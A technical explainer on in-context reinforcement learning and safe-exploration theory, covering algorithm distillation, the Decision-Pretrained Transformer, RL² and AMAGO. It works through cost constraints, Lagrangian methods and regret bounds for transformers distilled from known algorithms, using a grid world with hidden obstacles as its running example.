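# In-context reinforcement learning and the theory of safe exploration

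## How a model learns by trial and error inside its context window

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Ordinarily, an optimiser improves the agent by adjusting the weights of its neural network after each batch of experience. In in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL), the weights stay fixed. A network already trained on many tasks receives its current situation in a new task, along with a record of its past actions there and their results. This record is the context, and the network's actions improve as it grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect in-context improvement. The usual explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that the network's forward pass (the computation that leads from input to action) has come to implement some reinforcement learning algorithm.

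The idea of in-context reinforcement learning dates from 2016, and the name from 2022. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes most of the work as training small models from scratch in games or robotics.

The theory of safe exploration is older than in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). It studies how an agent can learn without doing too much damage along the way, and its theorems mostly concern algorithms whose update rule was written by a person. An ICRL agent learns its update rule during training. Whether the theorems can guarantee anything about such an agent depends a good deal on how it was trained, so the training methods need to be examined first.

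### A grid world with a hidden goal

The running example is based on SafeDarkRoom, a grid world introduced in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). The grid is nine cells by nine, with one goal cell and, say, 25 obstacle cells, all of them invisible. The agent starts in the centre and observes only its own coordinates and the rewards and costs of its moves. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, but the agent can keep moving, so every mistake is recoverable. The example takes its actions and episode length from Dark Room, the older version without obstacles. The agent can step left, right, up or down, or stay put, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps.

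The cell that the agent occupies is the *state* $s$, its move is the *action* $a$, and the number it receives is the *reward* $r$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from the centre to the goal or the time limit, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. The states, actions and rewards, together with the rule for how actions change the state, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *task* is one such process, here one placement of goal and obstacles, so moving the goal creates a new task.

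The *value function* $v_\pi(s)$ is the reward that a policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. For a policy that walks straight to a goal three steps away, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A learning agent does not start out with this function, so many algorithms train a second network to estimate it from experience. That network is the *critic*, and the one that picks the actions is the *actor*. (Critics often score pairs of state and action, written $Q(s,a)$, which makes them handy for comparing moves.)

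*Regret* is the price of learning. Over $K$ episodes it is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_k) \big)$$

where $V$ is the expected return of a policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the task and $\pi_k$ is the one that the agent follows in episode $k$. The best policy in the grid world earns its 1 every time, since even a corner is only eight steps from the centre. An agent that misses the goal for six episodes and never misses it again has lost 6.

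Regret does not take the obstacles into account, so two agents can have the same regret even if one hit three obstacles and the other sixty. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) accounts for collisions by adding a separate cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\delta$. The agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total cost of an episode at or below $\delta$. One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but enough reward could then offset any number of collisions, whereas the budget limits the expected cost regardless of reward.

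The agent's coordinates in this room are the same whether the goal lies in the north-east or the south-west corner, so no fixed policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ can do well on every task. The policy needs a memory. In ICRL, the policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, H)$, where the context $H$ contains all finished episodes of the present task plus the current one so far, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

### Distilling a learning algorithm

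Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, gave the field its name and its best-known recipe. Algorithm distillation (AD) treats learning as a kind of text that a sequence model can continue. It goes like this:

1. Draw a task at random and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it, from scratch, until it converges. Save the whole learning history: every observation, action and reward, from the first blunders to the competent end. Do this for many tasks. For the Dark Room experiments Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories from A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that they ran with 100 parallel actors.
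2. Cut random stretches out of these histories, each long enough to cross several episodes. (Whole histories would be too expensive, because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length.)
3. Train a causal transformer, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions, to predict every action in the stretch from what came before it.
4. Put the trained transformer into a new task with frozen weights and an empty context. Sample an action, append the result to the context, and repeat. The context is a queue of the last $c$ transitions, so old experience eventually drops out at the far end.

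The loss in step 3 is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before it. Training on this loss is plain imitation, because the loss falls when the model gives a high probability to the action that the source algorithm (the *teacher*) took, whether or not that action was good. Rewards are part of the model's input but do not otherwise enter the loss.

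Imitation can produce a learner because the transformer has to predict how the teacher's actions change with experience. In a stretch from the middle of a teacher's run in the grid world, the teacher might find the goal in the north-east by chance, then head north-east more often some episodes later. To predict those later actions well, the transformer has to learn that the teacher tends to return to cells where it found a reward. This link holds in every task, even though the goal's location changes. When there are few training tasks, the model can reach a low loss more easily by memorising them, and the experiments support this. In Dark Key-to-Door, a variant with a hidden key and a hidden door and therefore 6,561 possible tasks, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones. Training on 37 to 151 tasks gave a weak effect, and the best models had trained on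 1,212 or 2,424.

The context has to span several episodes for this to work, for two reasons. First, the teacher's policy improves across episodes through many small updates. In a window shorter than an episode, the policy looks fixed, so the student can only learn to copy a fixed policy. Second, the running example ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal, so finding the goal is useful only if the discovery is still in the context during the next episode. With 20 steps per episode, visiting all 81 cells also takes at least four episodes, and more in practice, because the agent restarts from the centre each time and crosses cells it has already visited.

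Laskin and colleagues varied the context size and found that the model needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. (They name the environment as Dark Room in the text but Dark Key-to-Door in the caption.) The first signs of improvement appeared with a context about one episode long, presumably because a window of that length still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts.

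A long context is not enough by itself; the training data must also show an agent learning. As a control, the same team trained the same architecture, with the same multi-episode context, on expert trajectories only. The performance of this "expert distillation" model stayed flat or got worse over time in Dark Room, in a larger and harder version of it, and in a 3D water maze. Experts never search for the goal, so the model had no examples of the searching it must do on a new task.

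The student's learning differs from its teacher's, however. Laskin and colleagues took A3C histories of 2,000 episodes, kept every tenth episode and trained on the compressed record. The student then learned much faster than A3C had. In a ten-armed bandit (a task with no states, where the agent only picks among options with unknown rewards), they trained on problems in which the odd-numbered arms gave a reward 95% of the time, and tested on problems where the even ones did. The student still did nearly as well as its teacher, an algorithm called UCB, which is evidence of learning on an *out-of-distribution* task, meaning one unlike those in pretraining. But in the main experiments the gradient-based teachers still ended up slightly better than their students. The results are good on balance, but a teacher's regret guarantee may not carry over to the student unchanged.

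### Predicting the best action instead

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) of Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, drops the learning history altogether. Each training example has three parts: a set $D$ of interactions from some task, a query state, and the optimal action $a^*$ in that state. The interactions can come from anywhere, including a policy that moves at random. The model $M_\theta$ minimises

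$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta\big(a^* \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\big)$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions of $D$. So the model practises naming the best action on the strength of little evidence, then somewhat more, and so on. At deployment $D$ starts out empty, the model samples its actions from $M_\theta$, and each finished episode goes into $D$. The weights stay frozen, as with AD.

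The model explores even though this objective has no term for exploration. In the grid world, an empty context leaves the goal's location unknown, so the model's prediction of the best first move is spread over all four directions, and sampling from it sends the agent in different directions across episodes. A single recorded visit to the goal removes most of that spread. Lee and colleagues saw this behaviour in a ten-by-ten Dark Room with 100-step episodes, where the agent can stay on the goal and keep collecting reward. On goals held out of training, they gave the model interactions from a random policy with an average return of 1.1, and the model averaged 61.5. When the data included a transition to the goal, the model went straight there. AD did worse with the same random data. Lee and colleagues attribute this to AD being trained to produce a policy somewhat better than the one in its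 context, which may not be the best policy.

The optimal labels are the hardest part of the training data to obtain. Where no optimal policy was available, Lee and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on each of the 80 training tasks and took the labels from those agents. This reduced performance only slightly.

The labels pose a subtler safety problem because they come from a policy that in effect already has the map. If that policy steers around the obstacles in its room, it does so without having to find them, so the labels contain no examples of careful search. The model samples an action that would be right in some room compatible with the evidence so far, but the actual room may be different.

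Lee and colleagues proved that an idealised DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, a Bayesian method that draws one plausible task from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it. This equivalence supports DPT's regret guarantees, but it assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models behave like posterior samplers. In a bandit, a Bayesian's beliefs depend on what happened, not on the order in which it happened. One of their tests therefore compared a model's action probabilities before and after changes to the context that should make no difference, such as reordering it. The probabilities shifted systematically in all three kinds of bandit tested, even where the model's overall performance closely tracked that of a true posterior sampler. Making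 the models insensitive to order did not remove the violations. The tests used bandits rather than grid worlds, and the models still performed well, so the result is no reason to dismiss DPT. It does mean that good average performance is weak evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold.

### Optimising reward over many episodes

Moeini and colleagues' survey classifies AD and DPT as supervised pretraining, in which the model is given the right action and learns to predict it. In reinforcement pretraining, the model receives only rewards and has to develop its own way of learning.

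The original version is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which defines a *trial* as a series of episodes in one task. A recurrent network receives the state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state, which serves as its memory, carries over between episodes in a trial and resets between trials. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the total discounted reward of the whole trial, which Duan and colleagues note is equivalent to minimising cumulative regret in expectation. The method is called RL² because this slow algorithm trains a second, faster reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in the hidden state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains why this objective leads to exploration. If the score is the total reward over $K$ episodes,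 the agent makes up for time spent finding the goal in the first episode by earning more reward in the other $K-1$.

The training reward determines what kind of exploration the model learns. In their maze experiments, Duan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 0.04 for each time step and 0.001 for each collision with a wall. A policy that saves one step by hitting walls 39 more times therefore gets a higher total reward. The collisions are harmless in a simulated maze, but they clearly show that a penalty inside the reward can fail to act as a limit.

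How well does the slow algorithm do its job? With 50 arms and 500 pulls RL² collected 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical bandit rule. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network by supervised learning on trajectories that the Gittins rule had generated, and it matched the rule. So the network could represent the better algorithm, and reinforcement learning had failed to find it. (This is close to algorithm distillation, six years early.)

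*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) is a later system that applies the same principle with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. The transformer encodes the entire history, and two small networks on top of it serve as actor and critic. (The paper uses "CMDP" for *contextual* MDP, not constrained MDP.) Much of the engineering concerns the discount factor. Most earlier methods became unstable above $\gamma = 0.99$, which limited their effective planning horizon to about 100 steps. In the grid world that is five episodes, so a discovery that leads to reward only after that counts for little. AMAGO runs at 0.999 or higher. On a version of Dark Key-to-Door, it adapted several thousand time steps sooner than AD, whose pace depends on how fast the teachers in its data improved.

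### Which critics remain at deployment

An operator could use a critic that estimates cost to predict, before the agent moves, roughly how many collisions to expect from that point on. Only some of the four methods train a critic of any kind, and none uses one after training.

| Method | What the model learns from | Critic in training | Critic in use at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | The teacher's next action | None in the student; A3C and DQN teachers learn value estimates | None |
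| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | The optimal action | None in the model; PPO has one when it supplies the labels | None |
| RL² | Total reward of a trial | Yes: a second recurrent network estimates return, to steady the weight updates | None |
| AMAGO | Total reward over a horizon that can span many episodes | Yes: a critic on the shared transformer | None needed; the actor chooses the actions |

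AD does not carry over the teacher's critic, which is easy to miss. An A3C teacher has a critic throughout its own training, but the saved history contains observations, actions and rewards, not the critic's estimates. The student may or may not form something equivalent internally, but it has no output that would show those estimates. With AMAGO, the critic is still attached, so an operator could in principle keep querying it. However, that critic estimates reward, and on an unfamiliar task its estimates depend on generalisation as much as the actions do. Even SCARED, which Moeini, Kwon and colleagues designed for safe adaptation, trains a critic for cost and then lets the actor alone choose the moves.

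### Exploration after training has ended

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent trains in the same environment where it will be used. Collisions happen during training, often in a simulator, and what matters to a user is whether the finished policy satisfies the safety constraint. An ICRL agent's weights are already trained when it enters a new environment, but it has no finished policy for that environment and has to explore while in use. In their work on safety, Moeini and colleagues therefore ask for the expected cost to stay within budget in every test episode, including those in which the agent is still exploring.

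In the grid world, this problem arises in the first episode. If the 25 obstacles are evenly spread, nearly a third of the cells the agent could step on are obstacles. A first episode that visits 20 new cells without finding the goal would then hit about six obstacles, which exceeds any budget of five or less. The agent could instead stay put for 20 steps and hit no obstacles, but it would learn nothing.

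How much of the safety achieved in training carries over depends on the method. With AD, even if the teacher ends up perfectly safe, the student trains on its whole history, and a student that imitates well will presumably imitate the early collisions too. Reinforcement pretraining has an advantage because its training trials contain exploration. A cost measured over them therefore gives some evidence of how safely the model will explore new rooms, provided that the new rooms resemble the old ones and that an average over rooms is good enough.

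Both provisos are doubtful. The survey by Moeini and colleagues reports a hypothesis that early systems of this kind may simply identify the training task most like the present one and act as if they were in it. Later systems generalise better, and the survey lists the reasons as an open problem. If an agent learns this way, and its training rooms had their obstacles near the centre, it will treat the edge of a new room as safe until the context contains enough collisions to suggest otherwise. The context is empty at the start of the first episode, so any caution the agent shows then has to come from the weights, and so from what the training rooms had in common.

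## Stating the safety constraint for an agent that is still learning

An agent that enters a new room with an empty context will probably hit something, so a useful constraint has to specify how much damage is acceptable, over what period, and with what certainty. The constrained MDP is the natural tool, but its textbook form assumes that the agent can observe the full state of a single task. An ICRL agent does not know which task it faces, and its behaviour changes from one episode to the next. Including the task in the state removes both difficulties, at least in theory.

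### One problem for the whole deployment

In the grid world, let the state be the agent's cell and the map of goal and obstacles. The agent observes only its cell. When an episode ends, the agent returns to the centre and the map stays the same. A deployment of ten or fifty episodes is then one long run in a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this construction as a "hidden-model MDP", in which the true model is one of a finite list and the agent starts with a probability for each. If no obstacle can be on the start or the goal, the list for this grid world has about $2 \times 10^{22}$ entries.

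The context is the agent's evidence about the map. An ideal Bayesian agent could compress it into a belief, which assigns a probability to each map. To plan under a budget, it would also track the accumulated cost, and *Constrained Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) plans using this pair. A transformer doesn't have to compute a belief. With $\theta$ fixed, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, H)$ assigns action probabilities for every possible history, so it is a single *history-dependent policy*. This policy stays the same across episodes, and the agent acts differently in episode nine than in episode one because its input has changed.

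So CMDP theory applies in principle. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for discounted problems, an optimal history-dependent policy exists whenever the constraint is feasible. But that policy can be hard to find. A 20-step episode with five possible moves allows about 95 trillion action sequences, and ten episodes allow about $10^{140}$. Exact planning in a POMDP is intractable in general even when the model is known, and when it is unknown, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially.

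Practical systems therefore cut the history short, as algorithm distillation does with its queue of recent transitions. This can break the constraint, because a policy that stays within budget in the shortened problem may exceed it in the real one. Zaccaria and colleagues bound the error for a window of $l$ steps. The discounted cost in the two problems differs by at most

$$\Delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

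where $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how fast old differences in belief fade. A designer who lowers the budget by $\Delta(l)$ in the shortened problem gets policies that satisfy the original one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the error falls below one collision at a window of 94 steps.

The bound assumes that old differences in belief fade, but in the grid world they need not. Suppose one agent has hit an obstacle just north of the centre and another has found the same cell free. Both return to the centre and stay there. Their next observations are identical and contain no information about the northern cell, so their beliefs differ as much as before, however long they wait. A fixed hidden map therefore gives $\kappa = 0$, and the bound no longer shrinks as the window grows. An agent whose queue has dropped an old collision can hit the same obstacle again, and this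 theorem does not limit how often.

### From average cost to no violation at all

Let $C_k$ be the total cost of episode $k$ and $\delta$ the budget. The main constraints, roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average expected cost | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta$ |
| Expected cost in each episode | $\mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta$ for every $k$ |
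| Bounded probability of overspending | $P(C_k > \delta) \le \varepsilon$ for every $k$ |
| No violation at any step | The cost paid so far in the episode never exceeds $\delta$, with probability 1 |

The order is only rough because a bound on the probability of violations does not limit their size. With a budget of 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent could incur a cost of 5 in nine episodes out of ten and 20 in the tenth, for an expected cost of 6.5, which exceeds the budget. The last condition, however, implies all the others.

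Expected cost is the popular choice. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one reason is that it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the methods for estimating value functions carry over. Published work on safe ICRL also uses expected cost, but in two versions. For SCARED, Moeini and colleagues apply the budget to each episode. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to the average over the $K$ episodes. This change is easy to overlook because the paper's method, Q-Barrier, adds a shield to a SCARED policy, and the two papers share several authors. A later paper from the same group, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), returns to the per-episode version.

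Suppose the budget is 5 and an agent's expected cost is 14 in the first episode and 4 in each of the next nine. The average is 5, so the agent satisfies Q-Barrier's constraint but violates SCARED's. We would expect this pattern from an agent that learns well, since its worst episodes come at the start. If the deployment lasted fifty episodes and the expected cost stayed at 4 after the first, the average would be within the budget even if the agent hit an obstacle on all 20 steps of the first episode. The averaged constraint therefore restricts early episodes less as the deployment gets longer.

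Even the per-episode version leaves open what the expectation averages over. SCARED's formulation refers to a single new task, but benchmark curves average over many test tasks, so low costs in sparse rooms can offset high costs in crowded ones. Averaging over the agent's possible observations causes a similar problem. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels with an expected-cost budget of 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of rocky ground, which costs 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, but the optimal policy still enters. This policy satisfies the constraint because its expected cost before the sensor reading is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$.

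Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". To prevent it, they reapply the constraint at every history, so that the expected total of past and future costs, given what the agent has observed, stays within budget. An ICRL version would at least condition the expected cost of each episode on the context at its start. That is arguably closer to what an operator means by a budget, since no one would approve the rover's drive after seeing the sensor reading.

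Even if the expected cost is 5, most episodes can exceed 5. For example, five episodes in six could cost 6 each and the sixth nothing. In the grid world, exceeding 5 means at least six collisions, so by Markov's inequality, limiting the expected cost to 0.6 keeps the probability of exceeding 5 at or below 10%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea for the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of having any is also at most $\varepsilon$. The reverse does not hold, so the cost-based condition can reject policies that are safe enough. An agent that is on obstacles for all 20 steps in one episode out of a hundred has a 1% probability of a violation but an expected 0.2 unsafe steps. Averaging the probability of safety over time steps without tightening the tolerance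 can instead accept policies that are not safe enough. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that this condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

The strictest constraint requires that the agent never exceed its budget, even with bad luck. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles this by adding the accumulated cost to the state, so that the policy can rule out any action that might exceed the budget. An agent in the grid world can meet this constraint with a budget of 5 by stepping back after every collision and, after the fifth, moving only over cells it knows to be free. This works because a collision costs exactly 1, the obstacles don't move, and the agent observes every cost.

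With a budget of zero, the rule fails at the first move, because any neighbouring cell could be an obstacle. Constraints that must hold at every step regardless of chance are much harder to learn, and according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), designers often enforce them with an external mechanism such as a safety filter. But a filter needs a way to test the constraint. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a formula can test, from implicit ones, which the system has to learn to test. Avoiding hidden obstacles is an implicit constraint, so in a new room a filter starts with no more information than the agent.

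### Counting the overspending

Now suppose the budget is 5 and each episode costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent cannot predict which. The expected cost of every episode is 5, regardless of what happened in earlier ones, so every constraint on expected cost is satisfied even though about half the episodes exceed the budget.

How bad this looks over a whole deployment depends on the definition of cumulative violation. Two are in use, with $[x]_+$ standing for the larger of $x$ and zero:

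$$V_{\text{cancel}}(K) = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - \delta)\Big]_+ \qquad V_{\text{no cancel}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} [C_k - \delta]_+$$

In the first measure, a zero-cost episode offsets a high-cost one. Ten episodes with five of each kind give a violation of zero, and the expected violation over ten episodes is about 6.2. In the second, each high-cost episode adds 5 and zero-cost episodes subtract nothing, so the expected violation is 2.5 per episode, or 25 over ten.

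Many theorems replace the realised cost $C_k$ with its expected value $\mathbb{E}[C_k]$. In the example, both measures then come to zero, because each episode's expected cost equals the budget. A theorem can therefore rule out cancellation between episodes but still allow it between low-cost and high-cost runs of the same episode. The theoretical analysis of SCARED allows this, because its penalty applies to the positive part of expected cost minus budget. The training code is stricter and penalises episodes whose realised cost exceeds the budget. In the distillation paper, Kwon and colleagues measure the excess of realised costs, which is 25 in the example.

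The right definition depends on the harm. If the constraint limits the use of fuel or money, savings in one episode can offset overuse in another, so cancellation makes sense. It doesn't make sense for collisions, because an episode without collisions doesn't repair what the robot hit in the previous one.

### What a Lagrange multiplier controls

Most methods for CMDPs turn the constraint into a price. The *Lagrangian* of a problem with return $J(\pi)$ and expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is

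$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \delta\big)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The maximum is never below the best return within budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget loses nothing from the second term. Minimising this maximum over $\lambda$ gives the tightest such bound, and the search for that $\lambda$ is the *dual problem*. If the bound equals the best return within budget, the problem has a *zero duality gap*, and solving the dual gives the right optimal value.

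Say that a bold policy in the grid world has a return of 1 and a cost of 10, a careful one has a return of 0.4 and a cost of 0, and the budget is 5. At $\lambda = 0.06$ both score 0.7 on the Lagrangian, and 0.7 is the solution of the dual problem. The best return within budget is also 0.7, and the way to get it is to toss a coin before each episode and follow the bold policy on heads. The agent then pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. An optimiser can thus arrive at the overspending of the earlier example as the correct answer to the problem it was given. (The recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues would forbid it, because the expected cost is 10 as soon as the coin lands on heads.)

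The gap is zero in this example because mixing policies mixes their returns and costs in the same proportions, which fills in the options between bold and careful. Without the coin, the best return within budget would be 0.4, and the gap would be 0.3. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of policies and approximately zero for sufficiently rich parametrisations, though it notes that this does not make every such problem solvable. The usual proofs also require a policy that stays strictly within budget (the *Slater condition*). In the grid world, staying put has zero cost, so any positive budget satisfies this condition.

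Moeini and colleagues write the safe ICRL problem with one Lagrange multiplier per episode and assume that its duality gap is zero. This assumption seems reasonable for unrestricted history-dependent policies, because such policies can mix other policies. For a transformer of fixed size with a limited context, it is an approximation of unknown quality. The assumption is more doubtful if the operator wants the budget to hold under the worst dynamics in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a problem with a non-zero gap, which closes only when the range shrinks to a single model.

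Even with a zero gap, a multiplier responds only to averages of the cost it is given. A-Lag, which Kwon and colleagues add to a distilled policy, adjusts its multiplier after every deployment episode by a step proportional to $C_k - \delta$, within fixed limits. In the coin-toss example, a high-cost episode raises the multiplier and a zero-cost episode lowers it by the same amount, so violations are added up but can be cancelled by later episodes. To control the probability of exceeding the budget instead, a designer can replace the cost with one that is 1 at the end of any episode that went over budget and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the budget, so the multiplier now responds to an average of 0.5 in the example, where the designer may have wanted 0.1. The new signal is sparser, and ten collisions count the same as six. The agent also needs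 the accumulated cost in its input to track how close it is to the limit.

### Who supplies the costs and the budget

All the benchmarks run in simulators, which track the obstacles and report each collision. Outside a simulator, someone has to build the cost signal, perhaps from a contact sensor, a damage estimate or a person who reviews what happened. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs available cost signals and a suitable budget, and that choosing the budget may take domain knowledge or calibration. SCARED trains on budgets between 1 and 15 collisions in SafeDarkRoom, so an operator who asked for 0 or 40 would be giving it an unfamiliar input.

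How often the cost signal arrives also matters. A policy that conditions on its remaining budget needs the cost of every step to keep that budget up to date. Updating A-Lag's multiplier requires only the total cost at the end of each episode, so an inspection between episodes would be enough for that part of the method.

The constraint still has meaning when the agent receives no cost signal, because the obstacles do damage regardless and an outside evaluator with the map could compute $\mathbb{E}[C_k]$. In some problems the agent can infer the cost from other observations, as the rover does from its view of the terrain. It cannot do so in the grid world, because its coordinates don't indicate whether a cell contains an obstacle. The agent can find the goal and shorten its route, which incidentally lowers the expected number of collisions. But if that route crosses two obstacles, the agent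 will hit both in every episode.

An agent that observes no costs can still keep its expected cost within budget, but only by relying on what it knew in advance. If it expects 25 evenly spread obstacles, each step onto a cell other than the start has an expected cost of about 0.3, so a budget of 5 allows roughly 16 steps per episode. This calculation depends on the assumption about the obstacles, which the agent can never correct without observing costs. In the tests by Moeini and colleagues, the obstacles are mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing, so such an agent would keep misjudging the edge throughout deployment.

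## Bounding the regret of an algorithm distilled into a transformer

A hand-written learning algorithm can come with a proof that bounds its regret, but a student distilled from it has no such proof of its own because its update rule exists only as fitted weights. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) bounds the student's regret in two steps. It first constructs weights with which a transformer reproduces a known algorithm, then bounds how far a transformer trained by imitation can fall short of that algorithm. The student's regret is therefore at most the teacher's regret plus an error term. The paper applies this argument only to reward, and a safety budget needs the same argument for cost.

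### Weights that reproduce a known algorithm

The first of the three algorithms they construct is *LinUCB*. It solves linear bandits, in which each arm has $d$ known features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. At every step, LinUCB estimates the weights from past rewards by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and uses them to predict each arm's reward. It then adds a bonus to each prediction and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms whose features it has seen little of.

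The regression is the hard part for a transformer. In the construction, successive layers run gradient descent on the regression problem. With an accelerated form of gradient descent, the number of layers grows only with the square root of the number of steps $T$.

*Thompson sampling*, the bandit form of posterior sampling, also requires a matrix square root, which the transformer's layers approximate. *UCB-VI* handles MDPs with finitely many states and actions. It counts the outcomes of each action in each state, then plans backwards from the end of the episode, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

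Ignoring logarithmic factors, the results for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $m$ steps are:

| Teacher | Layers in the transformer | Teacher's regret |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | $\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| Thompson sampling, linear bandit | $\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| UCB-VI | $2m + 8$ | $m^2\sqrt{SAK} + m^3S^2A$ |

For the grid world, with 81 cells, five moves and 20 steps, the UCB-VI transformer has a normal depth of 48 layers. But it is unusually wide, because each position in the sequence needs on the order of $mS^2A$ numbers, or about 660,000. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues train a model with eight layers and 32 numbers per position. Their construction shows that the larger size is sufficient, but a much smaller network may do the same job.

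### The error left by pretraining

The second step concerns what a transformer learns from data. For each training example, a task is drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$, and a data-collecting algorithm $\beta$ acts in it for $T$ steps. An expert then labels every step with an action. The expert may have information that the transformer lacks, such as the map of the room. The transformer receives only the context $H_t$ and the state $s_t$, so it can at most learn the expert's average behaviour given those. We write $\alpha(a \mid s, H)$ for this averaged expert.

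Let $\hat\pi$ be the model in the class that gives the labels the highest likelihood. If every reward lies between $-1$ and $1$, the main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\big|G(\hat\pi) - G(\alpha)\big| \;\le\; c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(N T/\eta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $G(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ over $T$ steps, averaged over tasks drawn from $\Lambda$.
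- $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem.
- $n$ is the number of training histories, and $\eta$ is the chance that they turn out to be unrepresentative.
- $N$ is the covering number, which measures the size of the model class. It is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class has one of them close by, with log-probabilities within $(nT)^{-2}$ on every possible history.
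- $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how badly the best model in the class fits $\alpha$. It is an upper limit, at every step, on the logarithm of the expected ratio between the probabilities that $\alpha$ and this model give to the expert's action.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the distribution ratio, which measures how much the histories of $\alpha$ differ from those of $\beta$.

The proof explains the factor $T^2$. Fitting by maximum likelihood makes the student's action probabilities close to those of $\alpha$, on average, over the histories in the data. If $\alpha$ acts for the first part of a run and the student for the rest, moving the switch one step earlier changes the expected total reward by at most the difference between their action probabilities at that step, times the reward at stake, which can be as large as $T$. Replacing $\alpha$ with the student for the whole run takes $T$ such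 moves. The bound must cover the worst case after any deviation, because the student may then face a history that the expert would never have produced.

For the UCB-VI transformer in the grid world over 50 episodes, $T$ is 1,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula requires on the order of $10^{32}$ training histories to bring this error down to one unit of reward. Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 histories for Dark Room. The teacher's own bound is also loose, since it exceeds the largest possible regret, one per episode, until the agent has played several hundred million episodes.

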